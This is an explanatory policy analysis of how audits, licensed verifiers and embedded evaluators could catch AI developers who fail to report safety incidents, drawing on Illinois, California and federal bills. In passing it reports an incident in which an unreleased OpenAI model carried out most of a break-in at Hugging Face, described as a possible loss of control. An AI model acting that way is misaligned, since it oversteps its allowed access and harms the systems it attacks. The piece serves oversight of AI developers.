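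This may be a drafting mistake. SB 315 lets developers follow a federal standard instead if that standard includes audits of incident reporting at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois, so the legislators seem to have thought their own audit covered incident reporting.

California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors, including the outside testers that the state will certify.

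The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois for the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months and could examine records and systems and speak to staff. Three of its provisions deal directly with omissions:

- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first.
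- The report would have to describe any significant limit on what the verifier could see.
- The person in charge would have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Three of its four kinds of incident don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. One of these is loss of control of a frontier model, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

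Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act allow security rules, and in Illinois a developer can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This addresses the worry fairly, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of log entries with what the developer reported. The FRONTIER Act would limit developers more, letting them impose on licensed verifiers only rules "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets.

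Congress hasn't passed the bill. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so the Illinois audits might never begin. Lau and colleagues report that one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. As of early December, lawmakers hadn't agreed on what a final law should include, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

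### Choosing and paying the auditor

SB 315 forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which the researchers chose the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

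Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI developer's records. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the central payment, but lawmakers could copy the whole arrangement. Illinois already collects fees from large developers and could use them to pay auditors it chooses.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifiers but would give verifiers another reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

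### How much a sample can find

Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of tests, alerts and internal incidents from the past year, and it should have reported 10 of them but didn't. An auditor reads 100 of the records, chosen at random. Each of the 10 has a 90% chance of being outside the sample, so the auditor has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of missing them all and about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

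An auditor who finds no wrongly withheld records in a sample may still have missed some. If 28 of 1,000 withheld records were wrongly withheld, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If only 10 were wrongly withheld, the auditor would need to read about 260 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The auditor must also recognise a reportable record, which is harder when the reporting rules are ambiguous. If the auditor recognises only half of the reportable records in the sample, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 falls from 65% to about 40%.

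Auditors can improve their chances by looking where problems are likely. Suppose the developer's monitoring software had flagged 100 of the 1,000 records, including 8 of the 10 that the developer should have reported. An auditor who read 50 of the flagged records at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 8, for half the work.

All these figures assume that the auditor is choosing from a complete set of records. If the developer has left out the 10 records, the auditor won't find them no matter how many others they read. A good audit would therefore start by comparing the set with something the developer's managers didn't compile, such as the monitoring software's count of alerts.

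### What an omission costs

Finding an omission will deter a developer only if the consequences matter to it. If a developer has a turnover of $20 billion and a 10% chance of being caught, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost it $100,000 on average, which is less than three minutes' turnover. The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for this developer. That would cost it $60 million on average, a little over a day's turnover.

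If an audit raised the chance of detection to 65%, the average cost would rise to $650,000 in California and $390 million in Europe. The Californian figure is still only 17 minutes of turnover, so fines would deter little more even with better detection, because the maximum is so low.

In Illinois, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation, so 10 separate violations could cost a developer up to $28 million. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a new violation, so a report that was 90 days late could cost $90 million. But courts often impose much less than the maximum, and a developer may gain a great deal by staying silent if disclosure would delay a profitable model.

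The calculation also leaves out reputation, lawsuits and lost permission to operate. Cruise, for example, lost far more from its suspended permits than from its fines. A developer that sells to governments and banks might fear losing their trust more than a fine. The chance of detection also varies, since an omission that leads to a disaster is much more likely to come to light.

### Evaluators inside the company

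An annual audit can find an omission months too late, while evaluators embedded in the company could notice one within days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its models or reacts to warnings. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument, since a model that OpenAI hadn't released carried out most of the break-in.

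Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has so far done more to fulfil the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

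METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for only certain kinds of information to be removed, including customer data, details of how its models are built and communications protected by legal privilege. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

The exception for legal privilege could matter more than it appears, because companies often have lawyers direct their incident investigations. Anthropic could ask METR to leave out the most revealing account of what went wrong, although readers would know that something was missing.

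Outsiders with this much access could leak secrets or become targets for hackers. But six people on company laptops add little risk when a much larger workforce already has similar access, and a developer can put them through the same security checks as its employees.

But six people can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

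Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while nonprofits in the pilots Anthropic was discussing would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that fund their own work are more independent but may not be able to afford a large team.

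On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised.

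No federal law requires embedded evaluators to tell the government what they find. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft would require registered evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. That would cover the most urgent omissions but probably not an early warning like the one OpenAI had in May.

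An embedded evaluator might have heard about the May episode that week, but only if OpenAI's staff had felt free to mention it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.
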